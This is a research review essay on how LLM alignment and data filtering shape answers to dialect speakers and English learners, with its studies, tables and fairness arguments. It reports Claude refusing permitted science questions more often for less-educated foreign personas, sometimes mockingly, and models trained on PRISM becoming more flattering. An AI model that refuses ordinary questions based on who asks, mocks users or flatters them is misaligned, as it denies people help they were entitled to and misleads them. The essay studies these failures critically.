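Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, came closest to testing whether alignment causes such gaps. They gave models the same task at several points in training to see when the gap appeared.

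### A guessing game in three kinds of English

The task used transcripts of a spoken game like Taboo, in which one player gets another to say a secret word without using certain forbidden words. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. In one Indian transcript, a player hints at "light" by asking, "what does we when its dark we will turn on?" Each model read a transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the secret word. An answer that also contained a forbidden word counted as wrong.

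The main comparison covered nine models of about 7 billion parameters. Two were base models (Llama 2 and Mistral), which had only been pretrained. Four were chat models built on them, and three were versions saved between supervised training and preference tuning.

The base models could hardly play. Llama 2 named the word about 5% of the time and Mistral about 8%, with a gap of roughly one point between the three kinds of English. After alignment, the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Most of it opened during supervised training, as these gains over the Mistral base model show:

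| Supervised version of Mistral | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (later became Zephyr) | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat (later became Starling) | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy for every group, but nearly twice as much for Americans as for Indians. Preference tuning then changed little. It significantly improved Zephyr's accuracy on American English, and none of its effects on Starling were significant. For these models, the requests and answers in the supervised data mattered more than the preference data, where most research on reward models looks for bias.

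The gap may have existed before alignment, since a model that gets only the easiest 8% of transcripts right has little room to show one. The base models might already have understood American players better but been unable to show it because they hadn't learned to follow the instructions. Mistral SFT's results are some evidence against this. It was right about 3.7 times as often as its base model, so if training had raised every group's accuracy by the same factor, the one-point gap would have grown to about four points, but it grew to 14. Showing the base models a few solved transcripts first, so that they could play properly, would be a better test. The study's prompt described the game but gave no solved examples.

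The three groups also played separate games with their own hints, so some transcripts may have been harder. Yi, a chat model from a Chinese company, didn't follow the pattern and gained most on Indian English (7.4 points, compared with 4.0 for American and 2.4 for Nigerian).

Ryan and colleagues downloaded finished models instead of training their own, so they could not test the effect of any single training choice. They leave that to later work.

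### Fluency taken apart

Dialect speakers may be perfectly fluent. A model could have trouble with learners' spelling, grammar, word choice or order of ideas, and a developer would want to know which. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to separate these possible causes in *Lost in Translation*.

They began with requests that Chinese users had really sent to chatbots, all for help with writing or translation. A model then translated each one into English several times, imitating a different writer each time. A rubric for marking learners' essays set the writer's level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five qualities:

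- **Content:** relevance and detail
- **Organization:** order and coherence
- **Vocabulary:** range and choice of words
- **Language use:** grammar and sentence structure
- **Mechanics:** spelling, punctuation and capitals

This produced 190,911 English versions. One of the least fluent begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The team gave 5,000 versions to 34 open models, and an LLM judge rated each answer from 1 to 5. The judge received a good translation of the original request instead of the version given to the model, so clumsy English couldn't directly lower the ratings.

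A request that scored one level higher on a single quality got an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, with content and mechanics having the largest effects. Answers from a model with ten times as many parameters were rated about 0.21 points higher. The effects of writing quality can accumulate, because a weak writer is usually weak in several ways at once. The main analysis covered four of the qualities, and if their effects add up, going from the lowest level to the highest on all four would raise the rating by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points.

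The models did not copy surface errors such as misspellings, but requests with thin content, weak organization or limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. This is a problem for people who use a chatbot because they can't organize a letter in English. The result comes from three of the 34 models.

However, with the other scores held equal, better grammar and mechanics in a request went with *lower* ratings for the writing in the answer. In a separate comparison of pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar also went with lower overall quality, as did a richer vocabulary in fiction. A more likely explanation than good grammar harming answers is that the five scores rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. The team left organization out of its main analysis because it overlapped too much with the other scores,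 but kept it in the two analyses where grammar came out negative. The broad finding that fluent requests get better answers is more reliable than the ranking of the five qualities.

Even the broad finding depends on judges of middling accuracy. The fluency judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the known levels of 656 learners' texts, and the answer judge's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's ratings of 100 answers. Random errors in the fluency scores would tend to make the measured effects smaller, so the weak correlations don't mean the effect is imaginary.

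"Content" is a bigger problem, because part of what the study counts as fluency is the amount of information in the request. The study told the translating model to make the ideas vague for the lowest content score and to include specific, relevant details for the highest. In any language, it is reasonable to answer a vague request more vaguely. Most of the original meaning did survive, though. People who checked 100 translations rated how well they preserved it at 4.13 out of 5.

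The study also applied similar filters to its own data. It kept a request only if language identification software assigned every sentence to the same language with a confidence above 0.6, which removed requests that mixed Chinese and English. It dropped 70% of requests shorter than 30 tokens, so it would probably have dropped one as short as the Manchester tenant's. A second language check, on the finished translations, may have removed some of the most broken English. The remaining requests are a model's imitation of Chinese speakers' English, which has different mistakes from a Turkish speaker's.

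### Requests that learners wrote themselves

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, paid 124 native and non-native English speakers to write requests instead of imitating their English. The writers worked from ten existing sets of tasks, such as paraphrasing a sentence or writing an article from its title. Each writer saw the instructions and the answer the model was supposed to reach, then wrote the missing part of the request in their own words. The team sent the resulting 12,519 requests to five models.

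| Model | Native, one right answer | Non-native, one right answer | Native, rating reviews | Non-native, rating reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet | 87% | 87% | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 75% | 79% |

On tasks with one right answer, native speakers had an advantage of at most about one point. The advantage was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Qwen and Sonnet, although Sonnet's figures for the two groups round to the same number. GPT-4o's gap was wider, at two points, between people who had learned English natively in a Western country and everyone else.

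The result reversed, by a larger margin, on the review task, in which writers composed a food review to match a star rating and the model had to work out the rating. Models did better with non-native writers, by seven points in GPT-4o's case. When GPT-4o got a Western native speaker's rating wrong, its guess was too positive about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for non-native writers. Perhaps Western native speakers soften their complaints out of politeness more than learners do. Models also did better with non-native writers on the tasks where the model had to write something, but for those tasks the team measured only how closely each answer resembled the model's answer to the original request.

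Everyone in the study had high school or university level English, and the team removed requests whose writers had misunderstood the task. The tenant, who writes "how i can write letter for him", may well fall outside the study's range. For educated learners, at least, the disadvantage on these models was small and depended on the task.

### Telling the model who is asking

The gap grew when Reusens and colleagues correctly told each model whether the writer was a native speaker. All five models then did significantly better for native speakers on the tasks with one right answer. When the team swapped the labels, only GPT-4o and Qwen still did. The label therefore had an effect separate from that of the wording.

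In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) isolated this effect by putting a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, while keeping the questions the same. One user was Alexei, from a "small village in Russia, not much school there", who likes fishing and old cars. Another was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston.

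In one version of the experiment, the team kept the biographies nearly identical and varied only education and country. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
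| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

The three models don't share one bias, despite the paper's title. Claude's accuracy fell sharply only for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's barely changed, although with another set of biographies it dropped two to three points for every less educated user, including Americans. Llama did badly with every biography, and almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so any biography seems to have distracted it. On the questions about misconceptions, though, Llama did better with the less educated Iranian's biography than with none.

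Refusals explain some of Claude's drop in accuracy, because they counted as wrong answers. Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, 3.8% from more educated foreigners, and 3.6% when there was no biography. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama refused less educated foreigners more often than anonymous users. When a Russian villager asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude said the question wasn't related to fishing or old cars and suggested another topic. It answered the same question for the other users. The team read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in under 1% of those to educated ones. Some of Claude's replies imitated the user's broken English.

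The team acknowledges that its invented users are caricatures and that few people introduce themselves this way. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations do collect such details. These three models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Typos and plain speech in medical messages

Most recent work on wording is in medicine, because an answer there can be plainly wrong and the harm is easy to see. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested how four models from 2023 and 2024 advised on patients' messages before and after nine changes that should make no medical difference. The messages came from 61 model-written cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit forum. Typos and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little experience with computers, and "colorful" language represented people who talk dramatically.

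The team checked whether each answer told the patient to manage at home. Because models' answers vary, the team subtracted the rate at which the advice changed when the model answered the unaltered message again.

| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice (points) | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
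| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but more of the models' mistakes were the kind that keeps a sick person at home. A developer who looked only at the accuracy score would have missed this change.

In a second test, on about 1,300 diagnostic cases, accuracy did fall. Typos lowered it by 7.0 points when the model read the case as a single description. But swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.7 points, and typing everything in capitals by 8.0. If almost any alteration lowers accuracy by about the same amount, the results show that these models were fragile, not that they penalized limited English in particular. Gourabathina and colleagues similarly say they wanted to show that answers change, not that any one alteration reliably makes them worse. Randomly inserted typos are also a poor imitation of a learner's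 English, because learners' mistakes follow patterns.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) collected treatment decisions from clinicians and AI models. The models changed their recommendations with the style of the language more than the clinicians did.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested broader differences in language than typos. A model retold 1,000 exam cases in three styles: a doctor's notes, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters averaged 63.5% on the doctor's version and 54.6% and 53.1% on the patients' versions. All twelve scored lower on the patients' versions, and the gap was as wide for larger models as for smaller ones.

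In one case, the doctor's version reports no hallucinations, while the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the doctor's version, 8 of 11 models chose the correct type of dementia, but given the patient's, 8 of 11 chose a different type known for visual hallucinations, apparently reacting to the mention of phantoms and missing the negation.

Three physicians checked 100 of the cases and found no missing or altered facts. But the patients' accounts were well over twice as long, usually added some medical detail, and were generated by a model with its randomness set much higher. The paper therefore treats the result as sensitivity to these retellings and doesn't claim that the manner of speaking alone causes it.

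### Low literacy, speech and newer models

There is far less evidence about people with low literacy. Studies of how well chatbots answer requests these people wrote themselves are hard to find, as are studies of people who speak their requests because writing is difficult. Researchers have mostly asked one model to imitate low literacy and tested another model on the result.

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, tested how the wording of medical exam questions affects a model's accuracy. GPT-5.5 rewrote each question in three ways, as a person with limited literacy, an ordinary adult and a college graduate might put it, and GPT-5.4-mini answered. It got 82.4% right in the low-literacy wording. Its best score was 83.4%, when expert instructions to reason step by step came before the original question. That one-point difference was barely significant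 (the plausible range runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points), and no other difference between two versions was significant. GPT-5.4-mini scored no better on the original textbook wording than on the ordinary adult's.

A model can be accurate and still leave out what a patient needs to know. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for such omissions by turning 60 low-risk health questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine, into 4,320 requests in English and Chinese. Half used medical terms and clear structure, and the rest used the less technical, less orderly wording of someone with low health literacy. Five models answered, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

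None of the five models gave evasive answers, and medically trained readers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five gave less informative answers to questions with low-literacy wording, scoring 0.117 points lower on a five-point scale in the overall analysis. These answers left out more key facts and gave fewer concrete next steps. They were less informative because the questions lacked medical vocabulary and structure; colloquial phrasing by itself made almost no difference (0.003 points).

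The effect is small compared with the differences between models. Answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the least informative of the five, were 0.79 points worse on the same scale than those from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most informative. That gap is nearly seven times the difference between writing like a patient with low health literacy and writing like a doctor. The rubric allowed plain language and marked answers down only for missing substance. This partly answers the fair objection that shorter answers shouldn't count as worse, since someone who asks simply may want a simple reply, but an LLM judge did the marking. A later comparison with 300 real posts put the models in much the same order, which supports the ranking but does not test the effect of literacy.

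The most encouraging evidence comes from a very small group of real users. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), four participants, more than half of the group, described making themselves understood to a chatbot in short, broken English. One was pleased that "it can reply a long long thing that is correct". Three had at first struggled to write detailed requests in English, and one had trouble with words in the chatbot's answers. The participants were describing how understood they felt, and nobody compared the answers they got with those a fluent writer would have received.

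Newer models appear to have smaller gaps than older ones, but the studies use different tasks, and nobody seems to have repeated one test across several generations. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, apart from some small open ones. A newer model could also misread the tenant less often and still serve fluent writers better by the same margin.

### Rival explanations for the gaps

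The patients' retellings suggest that too little dialect and learner English in pretraining, the most obvious explanation, accounts for only part of the gap. When Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's account as a doctor's note and then answer from that note, the gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Pretraining had evidently taught the models enough to understand much of what they were getting wrong, since they could often translate the patient's words when asked, but they didn't use that ability while working on the diagnosis. Rewriting is a risky fix, though, because it also led the models to invent plausible details. The base models' nearly equal results in the guessing game also seem to count against the pretraining explanation,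 but those models were so bad at the game that the evidence is weak.

Missing information could also explain worse answers, without any bias. Someone who can't explain a problem fully will get a worse answer from a doctor, a lawyer or a chatbot. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability* reports that accuracy fell in every model tested when the question left out clinical details, most of all examination findings and test results. This probably accounts for much of the "content" effect that Zhou and colleagues found, but not all of it. In 84 of the retellings by financially strained patients, the generating model had accidentally included the whole original case after the patient's story. Accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than on the doctor's version, even though no information was missing. The extra story could have distracted the models, and the 84 accidental cases are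 not a random sample.

When a request lacks necessary information, keeping more learners' requests in the training data can't supply it, but it could teach a model to ask. The tenant's "for him" needs one short question, which a model trained on ambiguous requests should be more likely to ask. The fluency study covered only first answers, so it can't show how many of the weaker ones a second message would have fixed.

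Models may also associate a user's spelling with traits such as intelligence. When Deas and McKeown had Llama 3.1 8B invent a message from someone "caring" and "unintelligent", it produced a request for help with a new laptop, full of misspellings. A model that links bad spelling with low intelligence may adjust its answer to match, much as the models in the biography experiments did when they were told about the user. Asking the model won't reveal this, because the models in Deas and McKeown's study described almost every user as warm and competent when the question was about "me".

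Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models learned some of this behavior from human feedback. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. They did not test either idea. The guessing game gives some reason to doubt that feedback is the cause, since preference tuning added little to the gap there. A reward model's bias also doesn't always reach the chat model. The reward model behind Starling ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, but Ryan and colleagues found hardly any trace of that ranking in Starling itself.

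The best evidence that the choice of requests matters concerns whole languages, not kinds of English. Zephyr and Starling both started from Mistral. Zephyr's supervised data were 99.9% English, apparently after strict filtering, while Starling's included two collections with many conversations in other languages. On a test of finding answers in a passage, given in nine languages, Zephyr did significantly worse than Mistral in six, while Starling improved in most. Both did worse than Mistral in Bengali, which was almost absent from the data that Ryan and colleagues could check. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language mix, but it fits the idea that narrow alignment data can make a model lose abilities it already had.

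One of those two collections was ShareGPT, which supplied about four-fifths of the non-English examples in the data for Tülu 2, another model in the study. The Tülu 3 team rejected ShareGPT for lack of user consent, not because of language, but a developer who drops such a source needs to find examples in those languages elsewhere.

Comparing the same two models does not support a similar explanation for dialect. Americans gained 14.1 points more than Indians from Zephyr's English-only data and 16.0 points more from Starling's multilingual data, so conversations in Korean or Spanish evidently don't teach a model to follow Indian English. Nobody counted how much Indian or Nigerian English either dataset contained or how much a filter had removed. The gap could have arisen because a filter removed those speakers' requests, because few of those speakers sent requests, or because most of the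 data came from other models.

Olmo 3 would be a good model for testing this, since its alignment data are public. Researchers could run the guessing game on its base model, with solved examples, and then on the model after each stage of training. If the gap again appeared at the supervised stage, they could repeat that stage, replacing some of the synthetic requests with an equal number of WildChat requests that the team had left out, chosen for their dialect or learner English. A smaller gap would be the first direct evidence that the choice of requests had caused part of it.

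## Datasets that choose people before requests

A developer who wants more requests from dialect speakers or learners won't find many in WildChat, where only about 0.12% of requests contain African American Language (AAL). The alternative is to recruit people first and collect whatever they type.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. They recruited 300 each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to stop any one region from dominating.

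Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI. The team asked for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, such as work, religion or family, and two about something that people in their community disagree on. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the top-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a profile that includes self-reported education and English proficiency.

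### Whose ratings count

Kirk and colleagues tested whether the choice of raters matters. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people from the American and British samples, found each panel's favorite model, and checked how the whole sample had rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. In the American sample, panels of 100 men also chose models that were worse for the population than those chosen by mixed panels of 100.

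The models picked by panels of 100 white Americans were slightly more popular with the population as a whole than those picked by mixed panels, but less popular with non-white Americans. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among four.

The paper also ranks the 21 models by region. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. These shifts are weak evidence that tastes differ by region, because only 60 participants came from Asia and rankings from even 100 randomly chosen people were noisy.

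These comparisons of finished models show that raters' backgrounds can affect which model wins, but they don't test what happens when a developer trains on the ratings.

### Different people, similar answers

Recruiting varied people achieves little if the answers they choose from are all much the same. Suppose two users each type, "I'm struggling with a loss," and one wants an answer that draws on their faith while the other wants a secular one. If all four answers are secular, the first user can't vote for what they wanted.

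For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that matched each country on age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among prepared answers to everyday requests. Some answers leaned toward tradition or economic and physical security, and others toward secular values or personal freedom. Preferences varied widely within every country. All 21 models tested gave English answers that leaned toward secular values and personal freedom, and by the study's measure the models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

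Making a model's word choices more random didn't fix this. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Telling a model instead to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

The team then retrained models on PRISM's requests, with GPT-4o choosing the answers that best fit a given set of values. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved the retrained models toward those values. Training on the deliberately varied answers, which came from one model, produced versions that beat the original models about 70 to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both chose the answers and graded the results, this shows that the models could learn the preferences, but not that people were happier with them.

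The study varied values, not style, but the same problem could arise with style. If a developer shows the Manchester tenant four long, formal letters, the tenant cannot choose a short, plain one.

Meta used the varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons. The annotators wrote some of the requests and also compared answers to a fixed set, so researchers could see where people disagree about the same request.

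A successor, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), avoids online recruitment by starting from surveys in which trained interviewers asked people face to face about their values. It samples 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and uses models to turn each person's survey answers into requests, each paired with one response that fits the person's values and one that doesn't.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
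|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 | 20 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | About 500,000 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% | None |
| Who wrote the requests | Participants | Annotators, plus a fixed set | Models |

PLURAL can include the values of someone who has never used a computer, but not their wording, because models wrote all of its requests, and all are in English.

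### Whether the trained models serve people better

Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants came back to try a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with two kinds of personalized model, without telling participants which was which. After the first message, participants chose the pooled model's answer 28.5% of the time and the original's 22.0%. After whole conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the original out of 100.

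Some of that gain came from longer answers. The pooled model's first answers averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the original, and its advantage shrank considerably once the analysis accounted for length. Training on PRISM also made the models more flattering, which participants tended to reward.

The experiment can't show whether the pooled model served learners better. Only 17 of the 530 participants rated their English as intermediate or basic, and only five had not finished secondary school.

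The evidence for countries is more direct. Agarwal and colleagues used PLURAL's data to train a separate version of one Llama model for each of five countries. They then asked people in three of those countries whether the trained version's answers or the original model's were more typical of local values. Indian participants chose the trained version about 72% of the time, Japanese participants 71%, and Brazilian participants 58%. The Brazilian result could be chance. Participants saw only requests on which the two models had scored very differently, so the difference on typical requests is probably smaller. In an automated test against an older cross-cultural survey, training on Community Alignment brought the model moderately closer to Indian values but not to Brazilian ones.

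None of these studies tested whether the models became better at interpreting dialect or learners' errors. A model can give answers that reflect Indian values and still misinterpret a request in Indian English.

### Who is still missing

PRISM required participants to be fluent in English. Only 49 of its 1,500 participants rated their English as intermediate or basic, and 43 had not finished secondary school, while 59% had a degree. Community Alignment adds Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian, but its annotators had to write requests, pass attention tests and, for 44% of comparisons, explain their choices in writing. Staff then audited the explanations. These checks are sensible, but someone who struggles to write could fail them for the same reason that their requests fail a quality filter. *PrimeX* (2025), an online survey of Americans' opinions, acknowledges that typing explanations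 burdened people with weaker typing skills.

Online panels also lack enough participants in some countries. Agarwal and colleagues had to drop Malaysia and Zimbabwe from their human evaluation because Prolific had too few there. Volunteers can be even less varied. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes a volunteer project covering 35 languages whose contributors were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26.

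Simulating the missing people is not yet a good substitute for including them. For *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each returning participant, using that person's profile. It picked the same favorite of four models as the person in 32% of trials, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another model rated how natural the messages were, counting informality and grammatical slips as natural. The people's messages scored 7.3 out of 10, and the simulated ones scored 2.3. Newer simulators may do better.

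### A separate cutoff for each group

Recruiting people costs much more than generating requests. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £2 per conversation, whereas the smaller Magpie model produced a thousand requests with answers for about $0.12. Changing how developers filter the requests they already have is cheaper than recruiting.

Suppose a developer has six requests from fluent writers and six from learners, and wants to keep the best four. The developer can use one cutoff for everyone or keep the top third of each group.

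| | All scores | Kept with one cutoff | Kept with a cutoff per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writers | 92, 85, 81, 74, 62, 50 | 92, 85, 81 | 92, 85 |
| Learners | 83, 72, 66, 58, 47, 40 | 83 | 83, 72 |
| Average score of the four | | 85.25 | 83 |

Using separate cutoffs for fluent writers and learners replaces a fluent writer's request that scored 81 with a learner's request that scored 72. This lowers the average score by 2.25 points and doubles the number of learners' requests.

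With larger numbers, keeping an equal share of each group can lower the average score very little. In the earlier example, two equally large groups had average scores 0.3 standard deviations apart, and a single cutoff kept 23% of one group and 15% of the other. Keeping 19% of each leaves the total unchanged and lowers the average score of the kept requests by only about 0.016 standard deviations. The drop is small because the swapped requests all come from near the cutoff, where scores differ little.

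A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean a better model, so the effect can only be measured by training one. The closest evidence concerns topics. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu and colleagues kept the best synthetic request from each batch, instead of using a single cutoff, to preserve the mix of topics. This raised the average result across two tests and two judges from 53.9 without filtering to 54.7, although scores on Arena-Hard fell with both judges. The paper's main results don't compare this method with a single cutoff, so they don't show whether preserving the mix of topics helped or hurt.

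Separate cutoffs for topics are also easier to apply than separate cutoffs for learners. With topic cutoffs, the tenant's letter would be compared with other letters instead of with programming problems. Cutoffs for learners require knowing who is a learner, and guessing this from people's messages is unreliable and raises privacy concerns. Neither kind of cutoff adds requests that nobody sent, so if AAL makes up 0.12% of the requests before filtering, equal retention rates leave it at 0.12%.

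### Publishing retention rates

A developer could also run its filter on texts whose dialect or fluency is known and publish the share of each group's texts that the filter keeps. The developer would not have to guess about real users, and outsiders could compare filters.

At least two studies have suitable texts. The fluency study by Zhou and colleagues has the same requests written at specified levels of fluency, and *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) has 2,850 multiple-choice questions in both mainstream English and AAL. But models or software made these variants, so a filter could treat them differently from people's own writing.

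PRISM would be a better test in one respect, because its participants wrote their own requests and reported their own English proficiency. The 49 people with intermediate or basic English should account for roughly 260 conversations. If a filter keeps about 23% of requests, as RIP did, chance could move the rate for 260 opening messages by about five percentage points in either direction. The margin would be wider still because each person wrote several of the messages. A sample this size could reveal a severe bias but not a moderate one. With 1,000 requests from each of two groups, a gap of about four points would be detectable.

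No study appears to have tested whether publishing such rates leads developers to change their filters. A developer could also tune a filter to pass a well-known set of test texts without treating real users' requests any better, so auditors would need to keep some texts private.

### Rewriting requests into standard English

The last of the easier remedies is to leave the training data unchanged and have a model rewrite each request in standard English before answering it. The best evidence that this helps comes from Singh and colleagues' medical cases, where rewriting patients' accounts as doctors' notes made the models more accurate. But those accounts were long stories in fluent English, so the gain may not extend to requests written in dialect or with learners' errors.

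Even a perfect translation from AAL into mainstream English would probably recover at most about 3 points of accuracy, since chat models lost only about that much on Elle's reasoning problems in AAL. A newer model may gain even less, since low-literacy wording barely affected GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy.

Correcting learners' grammar probably isn't enough, because Zhou and colleagues traced weaker answers partly to a lack of content and limited vocabulary. A rewriter can improve the vocabulary, but it can add missing content only by asking the user or guessing, and the models in Singh and colleagues' study sometimes made up details.

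A rewrite can also change what somebody meant. In AAL, "my landlord be turning off the heat" means that the landlord does it regularly. A careless rewrite could turn this into "my landlord is turning off the heat", which describes something happening now. This matters in a complaint because a repeated problem may call for a different remedy from a single incident. In the Manchester tenant's request, the rewriter would have to pick one meaning of "for him". If it chose wrongly, the model answering the request would receive a clear sentence with no sign that the original needed clarifying.

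Showing users the rewritten request would let some of them catch mistakes, but people with limited English are the least able to check it. Giving the answering model the original request along with the rewrite would at least let it detect conflicts between them. Either way, the rewriter has to interpret dialect and learner English, so its developers still need examples of both in its training data.

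## When dropping a request is unfair

Dropping a request from a training set doesn't directly affect the person who wrote it. The Manchester tenant got an answer at the time and never learns that a filter later removed the message. Developers don't owe anyone a place in their data, and many people would rather keep their messages out of it. If dropping a request wrongs the writer, it must be for some reason other than the removal itself.

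Suppose a filter like RIP removes the tenant's request, and removes learners' requests more often than those of fluent writers. The developer trains a new model on the remaining data, and a month later the tenant asks that model another question.

### Worse help

The simplest complaint is that the tenant may now get worse help. A developer who offers a chatbot to everyone on the same terms gives some customers less if the model misreads them more often. Those customers may also need the help more. A fluent writer can fix a poor letter from the chatbot, but the tenant came to it because writing a letter in English is hard.

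This complaint holds only if the filtering makes the model serve learners worse, which nobody has established. If the new model helps learners as well as anyone else, the tenant has lost nothing, even if the filter dropped every learner's request. If it helps them less because pretraining included too little of their English, the tenant can complain about the model but not about the filter. On this view, unequal retention rates are a warning sign but are not unfair in themselves.

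Dropping hundreds of similar requests may well make a difference, even though dropping any one of them does not. The complaint of unfairness is therefore about the filtering rule, which the developer could have chosen differently.

### A language marked as deficient

Another complaint about dropping requests holds even if everyone gets equally good help. The survey *Language (Technology) is Power* uses *representational harm* for cases where a system portrays a social group less favorably than others, demeans it or fails to recognize that it exists. Researchers often justify their concern about such harms by pointing to later material losses, such as a missed job, that they haven't measured. Of the 146 papers on bias in the survey, 30 gave unfair allocation of resources or opportunities as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The survey argues that representational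 harm matters in its own right, because beliefs about a way of speaking often become beliefs about the people who speak that way.

Many Americans have long regarded African American Language (AAL) as bad English, and many still do. Its speakers are disadvantaged at school, when they look for housing and in court, where listeners misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. The survey repeats an account from an Apple employee who worked on English dialects for Siri, the company's voice assistant, and asked about African American English. The employee's boss replied that Apple products were for the premium market. A filter that scores AAL as low quality adds to this history. The survey raises the possibility that "good" language simply means language that existing systems handle easily.

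The best reply is that no AAL speaker sees the score and that it isn't about the language. RIP's score is meant to predict how useful a request will be in training, so dropping a request doesn't imply that it is worthless.

This reply works better for some filters than for others. RIP does not grade grammar, but Magpie's rating instructions call for well-formed requests, so a judge that follows them is grading the English. Users can sometimes see the effects too, since a model trained to prefer mainstream answers may correct or avoid their dialect.

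The tenant has a weaker complaint about being filtered out than an AAL speaker would. "How i can write" isn't regular grammar in a variety the tenant claims as their own, and the tenant would probably call it a mistake. But "my landlord be turning off the heat" is grammatical in AAL, so marking it down is wrong about the language as well as dismissive of the speaker.

### Whether a filter can disbelieve someone

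*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes a wrong done to people as sources of knowledge, which occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence supports. Fricker's main example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in 1930s Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black defendant whose lawyer has shown that he couldn't have committed the attack. Prejudice can also be subtle, as when a listener trusts someone slightly less because of an accent.

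Comparing a filter that penalizes the tenant's grammar to a listener prejudiced against an accent has problems. Dropping the request doesn't mean doubting that the landlord kept the deposit. Fricker also argues that credibility isn't something to share out like wealth, because a listener can believe everyone who deserves it. But places in a training set are limited when a developer keeps only the top quarter, so filtering raises questions of fair shares more than of belief.

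The idea fits users' feedback better. Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that landlords may keep deposits wherever they like, and the tenant replies, "no is wrong, must put in protection scheme". The tenant is right about most private tenancies in England. If a developer trains on users' corrections but drops this one for its grammar, the developer discounts the tenant's knowledge because of how the tenant writes.

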